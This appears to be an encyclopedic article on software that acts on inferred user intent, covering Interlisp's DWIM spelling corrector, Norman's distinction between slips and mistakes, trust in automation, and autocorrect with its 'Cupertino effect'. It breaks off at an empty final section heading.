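# Do-what-I-mean systems and interface agents: literal commands and inferred intent in the history of computing

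## The choice between what was typed and what was meant

A do-what-I-mean system acts on a guess about what its user wants, rather than only on what the user typed. The name comes from DWIM, an error corrector that the computer scientist Warren Teitelman wrote for the programming language Lisp. Spelling correctors on phones similarly guess which word a user meant. In the 1990s, researchers proposed interface agents that would watch a user, learn their preferences, and make suggestions or act on their behalf. Assistants built on large language models now take requests in ordinary language, and some can run commands and edit files. In each case, someone had to decide how far the software should go beyond the words it received.

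Teitelman encountered the problem in 1960, when he first programmed in FORTRAN. The language used the word DIMENSION to set the size of a table of numbers. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions the machine can run, rejected his program with the message "on line 70, DIMENSION is misspelled". In his 2008 memoir, *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman recalled being appalled that the compiler could identify the intended word but would not accept the correction and continue. He compared the computer to a parent who sends a child to its room for making a mistake.

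The complaint rested on the view that people's time is worth more than computer time. According to the memoir, Lisp programmers at MIT in 1962 handed in a deck of punched cards and collected the output a few hours later, or the next day if they were unlucky. FORTRAN programmers of the period mostly worked the same way, so one wrong letter could waste a morning, even though correcting it would have taken very little computer time.

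The compiler used literal execution, which means carrying out an instruction exactly as given or rejecting it if it is malformed. Teitelman wanted the compiler to act on inferred intent, which is what a system concludes the user wants, even if that adds to or contradicts what the user typed.

Still, literal execution has the advantage that programmers can predict it. A compiler that repairs words on its own will occasionally change one that was right, perhaps a name the programmer had chosen to resemble another, and the altered program may then run to the end and print wrong numbers. A rejected program delays the programmer by a morning, but a silent wrong repair could do more harm because nobody has a reason to look for it.

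### Why words and wishes come apart

The psychologist Donald Norman drew the distinction that is still most useful here. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) separated mistakes, which are errors in forming an intention, from slips, which are errors in carrying it out. Teitelman's misspelling was a slip, and so is typing the name of a new draft when you mean to delete the old one. Deleting the old draft on purpose, in the false belief that the new one contains everything in it, is a mistake.

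Norman (1981) based *Categorization of Action Slips* on roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection. Many of the computer examples are minor slips. On one system, pressing the "break" key ended a program and displayed a percent sign. Several students typed the percent sign, the result they wanted, instead of pressing the key. Other people tried to delete a file with the editor command for deleting a line.

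Text editors then often had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and users lost track of which mode they were in. Norman describes an experimental editor in which anyone who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and could not undo the damage. The editor had treated the letters as commands and carried them out correctly. Literal execution is therefore not always safer than guessing what the user meant, since here it was about the most destructive thing the program could have done.

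Slips and mistakes require different kinds of guess. A slip often leaves a trace, such as a misspelled word that resembles the right one or a command that makes no sense in context, and a program can sometimes repair it without knowing the user's purpose. A mistake may leave no trace, because the instruction is well formed and is exactly what the user meant to type. To catch it, a program would have to work out the user's larger goal, judge that the plan will not serve it, and overrule a person who at that moment wants the plan carried out. Norman argued that skilled people often make mistakes because they lack full knowledge of the situation, and that poor system design is one cause of this. His analysis suggests that designers can help prevent such mistakes by showing people the facts, without having the program second-guess them.

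The keystrokes alone do not show whether an odd but valid command is a slip, a mistake, or exactly what an expert wanted.

Other requests contain no errors but leave out details. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes a person who prints a draft letter, dislikes how it looks, and forms the intention "Improve the appearance of the letter." The person decides to change indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, works out that this means replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file, finds the editor commands to do so, and prints the letter again to see whether it looks better. In 1986 the user supplied all of these steps. Literal execution is of little use here because the original sentence names no operation. A program that accepted that sentence as a command would have to supply the steps itself, choosing among alternatives the user never mentioned, such as larger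 type or wider margins.

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) names two gaps a user has to bridge. The gulf of execution lies between what the user wants to achieve and the commands and controls the system provides for achieving it. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the user needs to know to judge whether the goal has been met.

Their account puts an intention like "format this paper" at the top and the shuffling of bits inside the machine at the bottom. Either the user or the system must supply the structure in between, and the more the user must supply, the wider the gulf of execution. Software that infers intent narrows this gulf by taking over part of the work. But it can widen the gulf of evaluation, because the user now has to find out how the program interpreted the request as well as whether the result is right. Norman's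 1986 chapter warns that a system with too little intelligence leaves the user struggling to translate wishes into operations, while one with too much can turn the user into a passive observer who no longer controls which operations take place or how.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how serious the gulf of evaluation can be. A relief valve received the signal to close but stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it was closed. According to Norman's 1980 report, the indicator monitored the control signal and not the valve, so the operators could see that the system had commanded the valve to close but not that it had stayed open.

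### Two ways for a guess to fail

A program that acts on inferred intent can act when the user did not want it to (unwanted action) or fail to act when the user did (missed help). Reducing one error usually increases the other. For example, if the sensor on an automatic shop door is made less sensitive, the door will open for fewer people who are only walking past, but it will also fail to open for more people who want to come in.

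Suppose that in one hour 50 people want to enter the shop and 1,000 others walk past. With the sensor at a sensitive setting, the door opens for 49 of the 50 customers and 200 of the passers-by, so about four in five openings are unnecessary. To reduce the draught, the shopkeeper makes the sensor less sensitive. The door now opens for only 30 passers-by, but it leaves ten customers outside.

Even at the stricter setting, where the sensor ignores 97 per cent of passers-by, 30 of the 70 openings are unwanted. Passers-by outnumber customers by twenty to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. The same arithmetic applies to any program meant to detect a rare need. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that designers often ignore the base rate, which is how often the need actually arises, when they set the balance between false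 alarms and omissions.

A better sensor, one that could tell which way people were walking, might reduce both kinds of failure, whereas adjusting the existing sensor only trades one kind for the other. The best setting depends on how much harm each failure does. A needless opening lets out a little warm air, so a shopkeeper can reasonably put up with many, but nobody would accept the same proportion of mistakes from a program that deletes files.

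*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that designers of warning systems generally assume a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, and so they set the threshold for an alarm low. But false alarms can also lead to missed dangers, because after enough of them people stop listening even to true alarms, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect. The same article cites work by Sorkin and Woods from 1985, which found that a person and an automated aid together may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. A designer who tolerates unwanted actions to avoid missing chances to help may therefore end up with many of both.

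### Trust that matches the system

How users respond to a system's wrong guesses depends largely on trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour, because people may trust a tool and still not use it, for instance when switching it on takes more effort than it saves. When trust is calibrated, it matches how often the system is right, and people rely on the system to that degree.

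People can rely on a system more than its performance justifies, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, or neglect a system that could have helped, which they called disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers they had been given. Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, so a system's unwanted actions can lead people to abandon it.

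These cases come from ships and factories and should be applied cautiously to a word processor, where the stakes are lower and switching off a feature may take a few seconds. If anything, these differences make abandonment the more likely failure in everyday software. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman took this view, warning in the 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that users will quickly distrust a program whose inferences are even occasionally wrong. He gave no figure for "occasionally", and he was arguing for a rival approach, direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects through quick, reversible steps.

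Over-reliance develops differently, since people stop checking a system only after it has been right fairly often. The problem may arise partly because people judge a system as a whole when its parts differ in quality. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes one function from another. A writer may have good reason to trust a program's spelling corrections but little reason to trust its rewriting of a paragraph, so a single level of trust in the program will be wrong for at least one of them.

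### Four questions to ask of any system that guesses

The evidence available to a program may be one misspelled word, a record of the user's last hundred actions, or a whole conversation. The FORTRAN compiler of 1960 had at least enough to match the misspelled word to the right one, which is most of what correcting a spelling error requires.

Any assessment of the harm done by wrong guesses has to include both unwanted actions and missed help. Teitelman counted the hours that programmers lost when the compiler would not guess. A full account would weigh those hours against the wrong results that a bad correction might have produced, and how long these might have gone unnoticed.

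Shneiderman observed that when an adaptive system makes a surprising change, users must stop to see what has happened, and may then be unable to restore the earlier state. Asking users to confirm the system's guess first is an obvious safeguard, but an imperfect one. When Norman and his colleagues watched people use an office copier that required a budget number, 10 per cent of the sample confirmed the number without checking it, though they had the chance.

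The user might set how confident a system must be before it acts, the designer might fix that level for everyone, or the program might adjust it from experience. Shneiderman wanted designers to make clear who is responsible for failures, which is hard to do when nobody can say who chose the level. In the compiler that Teitelman used, the designers had made the choice for every programmer, and the program went back to be corrected by hand however certain the diagnosis.

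## Interlisp's DWIM: correcting the programmer's errors

Teitelman acted on his complaint about FORTRAN several years later, at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) in Massachusetts, where he was building a Lisp system for artificial intelligence laboratories. In his memoir, he traces DWIM to a night at a teletype, a printing terminal, whose sticking keys doubled letters as he typed. Lisp rejected the misspelled names as unknown. He realized that any competent Lisp programmer watching over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for, and he wanted the computer to do the same.

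Accounts differ on when DWIM was introduced. The memoir gives 1970, while *Background and Acknowledgements*, the preface to the 1983 Interlisp manual, gives 1968 and cites Teitelman's conference paper *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (1969). In *A Display Oriented Programmer's Assistant* (1977), Teitelman recalled starting work on the spelling corrector in 1969. The 1970 date may refer to the version for the PDP-10 computer, to which BBN moved its Lisp at about that time. BBN and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which Teitelman joined in 1972, later developed the system together under the name Interlisp.

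By then typing errors were quicker to fix than with punched cards, because programmers sat at terminals connected to a shared computer and could retype a rejected line at once. Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, therefore focused on the interruption. He argued that retyping a misspelled request is a minor annoyance, but that a programmer who is already thinking several steps ahead has to break off and go back, which disrupts the work far more than the typing does.

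### From error message to repair

A Lisp program consists of lists in parentheses. The first item in a list usually names a function and the rest are its inputs, so `(ITIMES 3 2)` multiplies 3 by 2. The interpreter, which runs the program, may encounter the name of a function that doesn't exist or a variable that has no value. In either case, the Interlisp interpreter called an error routine, usually FAULTEVAL, which stopped the program and reported the problem. When the user switched DWIM on, a new version of FAULTEVAL tried to fix the error first.

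The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter lists the fixes in the order DWIM tried them. For a variable with no value, it looked first for a stray quotation mark and then for expressions in CLISP, an alternative notation described below. Next it looked for a 9 or a 0 inside the word, since on many keyboards these share keys with the left and right parentheses and appear when the typist fails to press Shift. It changed a 7 at the start of a word to a quotation mark for the same reason. It then tried any repairs the user had programmed. Finally, it compared spellings, starting with the variables of the function where the error occurred and then using a more general list. If nothing fitted, Lisp reported the error as usual.

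This order makes sense as a ranking by strength of evidence. A word like `9SUB1` has few explanations other than a missed Shift key, whereas a misspelled name may resemble several others.

After a successful fix, the interpreter resumed from the point of the error. DWIM also rewrote the faulty expression in the program where it could, so that the same error would not recur. *The Evolution of Lisp* (Steele and Gabriel, 1993) explains that this suited Interlisp because its programmers edited the program in memory and treated the file on disk as a backup. When they saved their work, they saved DWIM's changes with it.

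If Lisp could carry out an instruction, it did so literally, however odd the instruction looked. DWIM inferred the programmer's intent and attempted these repairs only when literal execution failed.

### Five errors in one function

The manual works through a function called FACT, which computes the factorial of a number N, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. If N is zero the answer is 1, and otherwise the function multiplies N by the factorial of N minus one. The imaginary user types this:

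```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N) (COND ((ZEROP N0 1) ((T (ITIMS N (FACCT 9SUB1 N]
```

The square bracket at the end is an Interlisp shorthand that closes all the open parentheses. Lisp accepts the definition because it does not look up the words until it runs the function. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, the interpreter runs into five errors, one after another.

| What the user typed | DWIM's correction | Did DWIM ask first in TRUSTING mode? |
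|---|---|---|
| `N0` | `N` and a right parenthesis | Yes |
| `((T …))` | `(T …)`, without the extra parentheses | No |
| `ITIMS` | `ITIMES` | No |
| `FACCT` | `FACT` | No |
| `9SUB1` | a left parenthesis and `SUB1` | Yes |

After the fifth correction Lisp prints the answer, 6. FACT calls itself several times on the way to that answer, but each error appears only once because DWIM has repaired the definition itself. The function now reads:

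```
(FACT (LAMBDA (N) (COND ((ZEROP N) 1) (T (ITIMES N (FACT (SUB1 N)))))))
```

Parenthesis errors were the most useful to fix automatically. According to Teitelman's memoir, a digit typed in place of a parenthesis was particularly nasty to repair by hand because it changed the structure of the whole expression. The programmer had to remove the digit and rearrange everything around it.

### Measuring a misspelling

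To correct a name, DWIM compared it with each word on a list and counted the disagreements, meaning letters that were wrong, missing or extra. It then computed a score:

agreement = 1 − (number of disagreements ÷ length of the longer word)

`CONX` differs from `CONS`, the Lisp function that builds lists, in one letter out of four, so they are a 75 per cent match, above the default cut-off of 70 per cent. DWIM therefore allowed one wrong letter in a four-letter word but not in a three-letter word, which would score 67 per cent. It allowed two wrong letters only in words of at least seven letters.

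DWIM also needed a single best match. According to the Interlisp-D Reference Manual, it would not correct `CONZ`, which is equally close to `CONS` and to `COND`, the function for conditional choices. By the same rule, it would not correct `CONX` whenever both names were on the list, but it would probably change `VONS` to `CONS`.

The formula ignored doubled letters, which a sticking teletype could produce, so even `CONNSSS` agreed with `CONS` at 100 per cent. It treated two characters on the same key as the same character. It also ignored a pair of swapped letters if the word had no other error, so DWIM could correct `NAD` to `AND` even though the word is so short. Users who typed fast could tell DWIM to ignore swapped letters in every case, on the theory that fast typists make this error more often. With that setting, `IPULX` agreed with `IPLUS` at 80 per cent, and without it at 60.

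These percentages measure how closely words resemble each other, not the probability that a correction is right. Scores in later probabilistic correctors might represent that probability. DWIM accounted for likelihood mainly by choosing which words to compare.

DWIM kept several lists of words it could use as corrections. They started with common Lisp functions and grew as the user worked, since defining a function or setting a variable added its name. According to the manual, each list had a temporary section of 30 names, or 60 in one case, and the oldest name dropped off when the section was full. Once DWIM had used a word as a correction, the word moved to the front of its list and stayed on the list permanently. Teitelman reported in 1972 that the lists typically held 20 to 50 words and that an average search considered only five. The short, personal lists made searches fast and probably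 prevented many wrong guesses, since DWIM could not wrongly choose a word that was not on them.

DWIM moved the proposed word to the front of the list even if the user rejected it. Because the search stopped at the first word with no disagreements, a rejected guess could become more likely to be proposed again.

### When DWIM asked and when it went ahead

Users could choose between two modes. In TRUSTING mode, DWIM made most corrections immediately and printed a line about each. In CAUTIOUS mode, it printed the proposed correction with a question mark and waited for approval, much as some coding agents now do before they run a command. CAUTIOUS was the initial setting in Medley, the version of Interlisp that the manual covers. It was also the more typical choice, according to *CLISP*, a chapter of the 1983 manual.

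DWIM always asked about a 9 or a 0 that might be a mistyped parenthesis, even in TRUSTING mode. When the user typed a command for immediate execution, it corrected most misspellings without asking, even in CAUTIOUS mode, though it told the user what it had done. *CLISP* argues that users would prefer an occasional misinterpretation to constant questions, since they could undo the result and retype the command. A correction inside a program deserved more care because it changed something the user intended to keep.

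In CAUTIOUS mode, the user could answer DWIM's questions by typing Y or N. If the user did nothing for a set number of seconds, DWIM used the default answer, which was yes for spelling corrections. The wait was three times as long for parenthesis errors, and the user could press the space bar to stop the timer and think. In the manual's CAUTIOUS version of the FACT example, the user answers three of the five questions and DWIM answers the other two.

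The default changed to no when the user had DWIM go through a program without running it, and Interlisp turned off spelling correction entirely when it compiled a program from a file.

The timed default suited the way people worked. Teitelman recalled that programmers would often start a computation, go for coffee and return to find it finished, with several corrections made along the way. In his account, DWIM defaulted to yes or no depending on how close the match was. Under the manual's rule, silence counted as consent, so the rule may have changed between versions. DWIM could not distinguish a user who had read the question and agreed from one who had left the room.

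### Undo and the claim that wrong guesses did no harm

DWIM's programmers could be this bold partly because they had also built UNDO. The command first appeared in BBN's Lisp in 1970, according to the memoir. Teitelman's 1972 paper describes how it worked. Interlisp's predecessor had two versions of each basic operation that changed something, and one of them first saved the old contents on a history list. The system always used the saving version for commands typed at the terminal. Programmers could choose the other version inside a program that repeated an operation so often that saving would slow it down.

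In Teitelman's example, a user removes a property from every member of a list called ELTS and then realises the list should have been ELEMENTS. Typing UNDO restores the lost information, and a second command repeats the operation with the right name. The user could also reverse an early mistake while keeping the work done since, or undo the UNDO.

DWIM's corrections could all be undone. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual therefore argues that "no harm is done" even when DWIM is wrong, because an error had already occurred and the user would have had to step in anyway. After a wrong correction, the user interrupts the program, types UNDO and makes the repair that would have been necessary without DWIM. The manual acknowledges one exception, in which a wrong correction starts a destructive computation and loses information before the user can interrupt, but adds that this had not yet happened.

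The argument works for a user who is watching the terminal, but it is weaker for one who has stepped away. Suppose a program uses two variables, RATE1 and RATE2, and the programmer has forgotten to give RATE1 a value. The names agree at 80 per cent, so if no other name is as close, DWIM proposes RATE2. If nobody answers within a few seconds, DWIM puts RATE2 into the program and continues. The programmer comes back to a finished calculation that used the wrong rate, whereas without DWIM there would have been an error message and no result.

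Here the programmer had not made a typing error, but DWIM could not distinguish a forgotten value from a misspelled name. The only warning would be one printed line. A programmer who overlooked it might save the altered program and keep using it.

The best-known story about DWIM concerns the exception in the manual. It comes from *DWIM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, and is best treated as folklore because the entry gives no date and doesn't name the programmer involved. Teitelman had supposedly added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the program that carried out commands such as deleting files. The editor there marked backup copies by adding a dollar sign to the end of their names. To free some disk space, a programmer typed `delete *$`, meaning every file whose name ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the interpreter reported that it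 was treating the command as `delete *` and began to delete everything on the disk. He stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen files.

Even if the story is true, it does not contradict the manual's statement about incidents, because it concerns the command interpreter, not the corrector inside Lisp. The Lisp formula would give `*$` and `*` only 50 per cent agreement, too low for a correction. But the story does show where the no-harm argument fails. The programmer had typed a valid command that matched no files, so executing it literally would have deleted nothing and left him nothing to repair.

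Interlisp sometimes corrected input that had not caused an error. If a user asked to see the definition of `FACCT`, which did not exist, the display function could have reported that there was nothing to print. Instead, its designers had it call the spelling corrector and show the definition of `FACT`. Making a correction when there has been no error matters a great deal with a delete command, but hardly at all here, because a wrong guess only prints a few unwanted lines.

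DWIM's rules for asking the user depended on the kind of typing error and whether it occurred in a program or a typed command, but not on what the corrected instruction would do. The designers did consider consequences elsewhere. Some parenthesis repairs required DWIM to run part of the program again, so it kept a list of functions that were safe to repeat and asked before repeating any others. A similar list of commands that were safe to run after a guessed correction would have excluded `delete`.

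### The critics, and the trouble with CLISP

Teitelman's memoir describes DWIM as BBN Lisp's best-known feature and says it was "in some cases, reviled". One complaint, according to the *DWIM* entry, was that Teitelman had written it to fix his own typing errors, so it often made a mess of errors in a different style. Some frustrated users claimed that the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

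The rules reflected particular equipment. According to Steele and Gabriel, the left parenthesis shared a key with the 8 on Teitelman's teletype, and DWIM had to change when keyboards with the parenthesis on the 9 became common. But users could set which keys counted as parentheses, raise or lower the 70 per cent cut-off, and add their own repairs. The word lists adapted to each user automatically.

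It is hard to establish how often DWIM guessed wrong. Teitelman wrote in 1972 that it "almost never mistakenly corrects an error", and his paper includes statistics from eight users at several sites, nearly all of whom did not know anyone would see the figures. But those statistics cover the spelling corrections DWIM made and do not show how many were wrong. Teitelman's claim and the Jargon File's jokes could both be accurate if DWIM worked well for people who typed like Teitelman and badly for some others.

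CLISP, short for Conversational Lisp, extended DWIM's guessing. Teitelman added it in 1971 to make Lisp easier to read, and in his memoir he counts it among the less successful features, "although loved by some". It let programmers write `N*(FACTORIAL N-1)` in place of nested lists, and use words such as IF, THEN and ELSE. CLISP relied on DWIM instead of a separate translator. Lisp had no function named IF, so an IF expression caused an error, which called DWIM to replace the expression with ordinary Lisp.

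This created ambiguities that plain spelling correction did not have. A hyphen in Lisp can be part of a name, but in CLISP it can also mean subtraction. If a user who had defined a function `GET-PARENT` typed `GET-PRAENT`, the system had to determine whether this was a misspelled name or an instruction to subtract PRAENT from GET. It decided by checking which names existed. *CLISP* gives an extreme example in which the user might have to answer three questions in a row about one short expression. The designers were proud of this tolerance and showed it off with a factorial function that the system could translate correctly despite `IFF` for IF, `ESLE` for ELSE and `FACTTORIAL` for the function's own name.

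Christian Queinnec objected to this kind of leniency in the textbook *Lisp in Small Pieces*. Discussing ways to make Lisp accept more expressions, he cited DWIM's ability to recover from `(1 + 2)`, which standard Lisp would reject because 1 is not a function. He called such innovations dangerous because they reduce the number of expressions that count as errors, and so hide mistakes that would otherwise be easy to detect. He added that they save little code and that programmers rarely use them. Daly (2023) posted the passage to an Interlisp mailing list in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*.

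Larry Masinter, a principal architect of Interlisp, replied in the same thread that "DWIM was the ChatGPT of the day". He pointed out that DWIM usually acted only where Lisp would otherwise have signalled an error, and that it normally translated an expression once, replacing it in the source code with ordinary Lisp. The first point does not really answer Queinnec, who wanted the error signalled. The second is stronger, because a programmer can inspect the changed code. DWIM also printed a notice when it corrected a misspelling. The objection applies more to CLISP, which translated well-formed expressions without any notice.

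Masinter also wrote that he never used CLISP's arithmetic notation, only its shorthand for records. That fits Queinnec's remark about rare use, but it does not show that bad guesses put people off. Steele and Gabriel describe a series of attempts to give Lisp a more conventional notation, none of which won lasting acceptance. One reason they suggest is that Lisp programmers invent too many operations to give each one a symbol. Another is that Lisp programmers often write programs that manipulate other programs, so they like programs to look like the lists that represent them. Both reasons would apply to CLISP even if it had never misread an expression.

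### DWIM as a way of designing interfaces

In *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981), Teitelman and Masinter defended DWIM on broader grounds, as the embodiment of a philosophy of interface design, though they wrote that most users thought of it as a single package. They argued that a system should try to find a reasonable interpretation for input it does not recognise. Users should feel that they are conversing with an agent that interprets requests in context, and they should not have to stop to supply obvious corrections or details.

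On this view, the spelling corrector was one example among many. A programmer who had just defined a function could type `PP()`, a print command with no argument, and Interlisp would display that function. In the display system Teitelman described in 1977, a user could point to roughly where a menu should go, and the system would move it so that it did not cover other windows. Teitelman cited this as an instance of "Do What I Mean". Such guesses are easy to defend because the user sees the result at once and can correct it in a second or two.

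The defence depends heavily on the word "obvious". A missing parenthesis may be obvious to any Lisp programmer, as Teitelman realised at the teletype. The command interpreter in the Jargon File story also applied its correction as if it were obvious, although it had no information about why the user wanted to delete files.

Teitelman recognized this limitation in the 1972 paper, where he called the existing system "relatively simplistic" and hoped to find a way to represent the intent behind a request, so that users could be less specific and the program could take more initiative. DWIM could identify `FACCT` as a probable misspelling of `FACT`, but it had no representation of what a factorial was or why the user wanted one.

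## Autocorrect, the Cupertino effect and gene names turned into dates

DWIM usually began its repairs after Lisp had failed to run something, so there was nearly always an error to find. Nothing halts when a writer misspells a word in English prose, so word processors compare each word with a stored list and treat any word missing from it as a possible misspelling. The missing word may just as well be a surname, a technical term or a recent coinage.

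Early spelling checkers left the choice of correction to the writer. *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) describes a program, `correct`, that took the words rejected by the Unix checker `spell` and listed possible corrections for each, sorted by probability. Over the next two decades, programmers made the software choose corrections itself, first for a list of common errors in Microsoft Word and later for nearly everything people typed on a phone.

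### A list of errors and a space bar

When Dean Hachamovitch joined the Word team in the early 1990s, the program already had a glossary. A user could type "insert logo" and press F3, and Word would replace the phrase with the company's logo. *The Fasinatng … Frustrating … Fascinating History of Autocorrect* (Lewis-Kraus, 2014) describes how Hachamovitch adapted the glossary to correct typing errors. In the first version, the writer pressed the left arrow and F3 to turn "teh" into "the". Hachamovitch then realised that the space bar could trigger the replacement automatically, since writers press it after almost every English word.

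Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect at first used a list of common errors, not probabilities. It changed "seperate" to "separate" and left unlisted words alone. Such a list does little harm, since hardly anyone types "teh" on purpose. General rules caused more trouble. For Word 6, the team planned to correct words with two initial capitals, changing "THis" to "This", but the same rule would have spoiled "CDs". Christopher Thorpe, a 19-year-old intern, compiled a list of exceptions from words that Microsoft employees had added to their custom dictionaries. These exceptions presumably worked best for people whose vocabularies resembled those of the employees.

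Some entries caused overcorrection, the replacement of input that was already what the user intended. According to Lewis-Kraus, Word changed "judgement" to "judgment", although nearly every dictionary accepts both, and "gorilla warfare" to "guerrilla warfare", although a wildlife biologist might mean the former. A checker that only marks words can also cause overcorrection if the writer accepts a bad suggestion.

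### How "cooperation" became "Cupertino"

Some older spellchecker word lists contained "co-operation" but not "cooperation", although both spellings are correct. When a writer typed "cooperation", the checker marked it as an error and suggested "Cupertino" first, after the Californian city where Apple is based. Hurried writers accepted the suggestion. Ben Zimmer, who explained the mechanism in *When Spellcheckers Attack* (Oxford University Press, 2007), had doubted that a dictionary could include "Cupertino" but omit "cooperation" until he saw one. DWIM's letter-matching formula would have ranked "co-operation" higher, since it differs from the typed word only by a hyphen.

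Translators working for the European Union named the problem. The earliest citation in Word Spy's *Cupertino effect* comes from a September 2000 article by Elizabeth Muller, which reports that most of the translators knew of the effect and had added "cooperation" to their custom dictionaries. That protected their own texts, but examples from elsewhere continued to appear. World Wide Words' *Cupertino* and Revealing Errors' *The Cupertino Effect* quote several from official documents.

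| Date | Source of the text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 1998 | European Central Bank press conference | "where the limits of this Cupertino would be" |
| 1999 | NATO report | "Organization for Security and Cupertino in Europe" |
| May 2003 | NATO Stabilisation Force article | "the Cupertino with our Italian comrades" |
| 2003 | EU paper | "the scope for Cupertino and joint development of programmes" |
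| January 2005 | UN report | "improving the efficiency of international Cupertino" |

Accounts differ on whether the user or the program made the change. Zimmer and Revealing Errors describe a suggestion that people accepted in haste. World Wide Words, whose author was still using Word 97, says the program replaced the word automatically when the language was set to British English. Both may be right, for different programs or settings. The finished documents cannot show which happened, since "Cupertino" looks the same either way.

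The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the writer accepted a suggestion, the safeguard of requiring approval failed because the writer did not read the prompt properly. Norman's copier users did much the same when they confirmed a budget number without checking it. If the software replaced the word silently, there was no prompt, and only proofreading could have caught the error.

In a comment on Language Log's *Cupertino Creep hits DC GOP* (2009), Zimmer called people's willingness to let such words through "the great mystery of the Cupertino effect" and said it baffled even members of Microsoft's language team. Part of the explanation may be that most suggestions are good, so someone who has accepted one after another in a long document may stop reading them.

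The same thing happened with other words that the lists lacked. In a California lawyer's brief, the Latin phrase "sua sponte", meaning "of one's own accord", became "sea sponge". Real misspellings could also produce absurd corrections. When a writer left the first letter off "identified", Word 97 offered only "denitrified", and a newspaper reported that police had "denitrified the youths". The program may have treated the first letter as correct because people seldom get it wrong.

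### The noisy-channel rule

A list of paired errors and corrections covers only the errors that someone has thought of. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories and IBM developed a more general method around 1990. It treats the typed word as a distorted copy of the intended one, as if the word had travelled down a noisy telephone line. For each candidate, the program multiplies two numbers:

P(intended word | typed word) ∝ P(intended word) × P(typed word | intended word)

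The left side is the probability that the writer meant a certain word, given the letters typed. It is proportional to how common the word is (the prior) times the probability that someone who meant that word would type those letters (the likelihood). Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* that the prior comes from counting words in a large body of text, and the likelihood from records of people's errors. For example, people often type m for n, partly because the keys are neighbours.

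Suppose someone types "ill". The writer may mean "ill", or may mean "I'll" and have skipped the capital and the apostrophe. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Intended word | Prior | Chance of typing "ill" | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ill | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.00095 | 35% |
| I'll | 0.009 | 0.2 | 0.0018 | 65% |

The last column shows each product divided by their sum, 0.00275. People who mean "I'll" usually type it correctly, but they so outnumber people who mean "ill" that they account for most cases of "ill".

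A keyboard that always chose the more probable word would therefore replace "ill" every time. Out of 100 people who typed it, this would help 65 and spoil a correct word for the other 35. Never replacing it would leave 65 errors in place but add none. Replacement produces fewer errors, but the errors may not be equally bad. Most readers will understand "ill be there at six" despite the missing apostrophe, while someone who correctly typed "my mother is ill" and sent "my mother is I'll" has more reason to be annoyed.

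Context can reduce both kinds of failure at once. After "my mother is", "I'll" is very unlikely. If its prior probability there is 0.00001 and that of "ill" is 0.002, the probability that the user meant "I'll" falls to about one in a thousand.

Jurafsky and Martin apply the rule to the typing error "acress", using word frequencies from about 404 million words of English. The rule ranks "across" first, with a product of 2.8 billionths, just ahead of "actress" with 2.7. This is the wrong choice, because the writer's phrase was "stellar and versatile acress whose combination" and the intended word was "actress". When the program also considers the words on either side, "actress" fits 210 times better than "across".

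The method can also be applied to words that are in the dictionary. Studies have found that between 25 and 40 per cent of spelling errors form real words, and a checker that only consults a list will miss them all. But checking real words also means that any correct word might be replaced. More careful systems therefore replace a word only when the alternative is more probable by a set margin, a simple form of action threshold. The odds in favour of "I'll" are a little under two to one, so a keyboard that required ten to one would leave "ill" unchanged.

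### From keypads to language models

Predictive text on keypad phones had to guess which word the user meant. Each number key carried three or four letters, and the user pressed each key once while the software looked for a word that fitted the digits. The sequence 2665 fits both "book" and "cool". Lewis-Kraus mentions teenagers who said they had adopted "book" as a term of approval because their phones offered it before "cool". Users who wanted to enter exact letters could press a key repeatedly until the right one appeared, but this was slow.

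Ken Kocienda faced a similar difficulty when he wrote the software for the first iPhone's keyboard, since people could not feel the edges of keys on a sheet of glass. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Kenneth Kocienda and Richard Williamson, part 2* (2017), he described the aim as giving users "what you meant rather than what you did". The first version assumed that users could spell but had missed a few keys, so it looked for neighbouring keys that would make a better word. It could change a five-letter entry only to another five-letter word. In Norman's terms, the keyboard corrected slips of the finger but did not try to correct mistaken beliefs about spelling.

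Kocienda's 2018 essay, *I Invented the iPhone's Autocorrect. Sorry About That, and You're Welcome*, says that he based the software on how common words are and on which errors people are most likely to make on a touchscreen. These are the two factors in the noisy-channel rule. He recalled that it was hard to decide how far the software should intervene, and he doubted that better data would settle this. To choose better, the software would need more information about what people mean, and he asked whether users would want it to rewrite more than it already did.

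In 2023 Apple announced that iOS 17 would predict words on the phone using a transformer language model, a smaller model of the kind behind chatbots. Prakash (2023), in *A ‘ducking’ annoying iPhone autocorrect issue is finally getting fixed*, reports that the model would also learn from each user's phrases. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, promised that the keyboard would learn the swear word it had long been overcorrecting to "ducking".

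### Whose names the software changes

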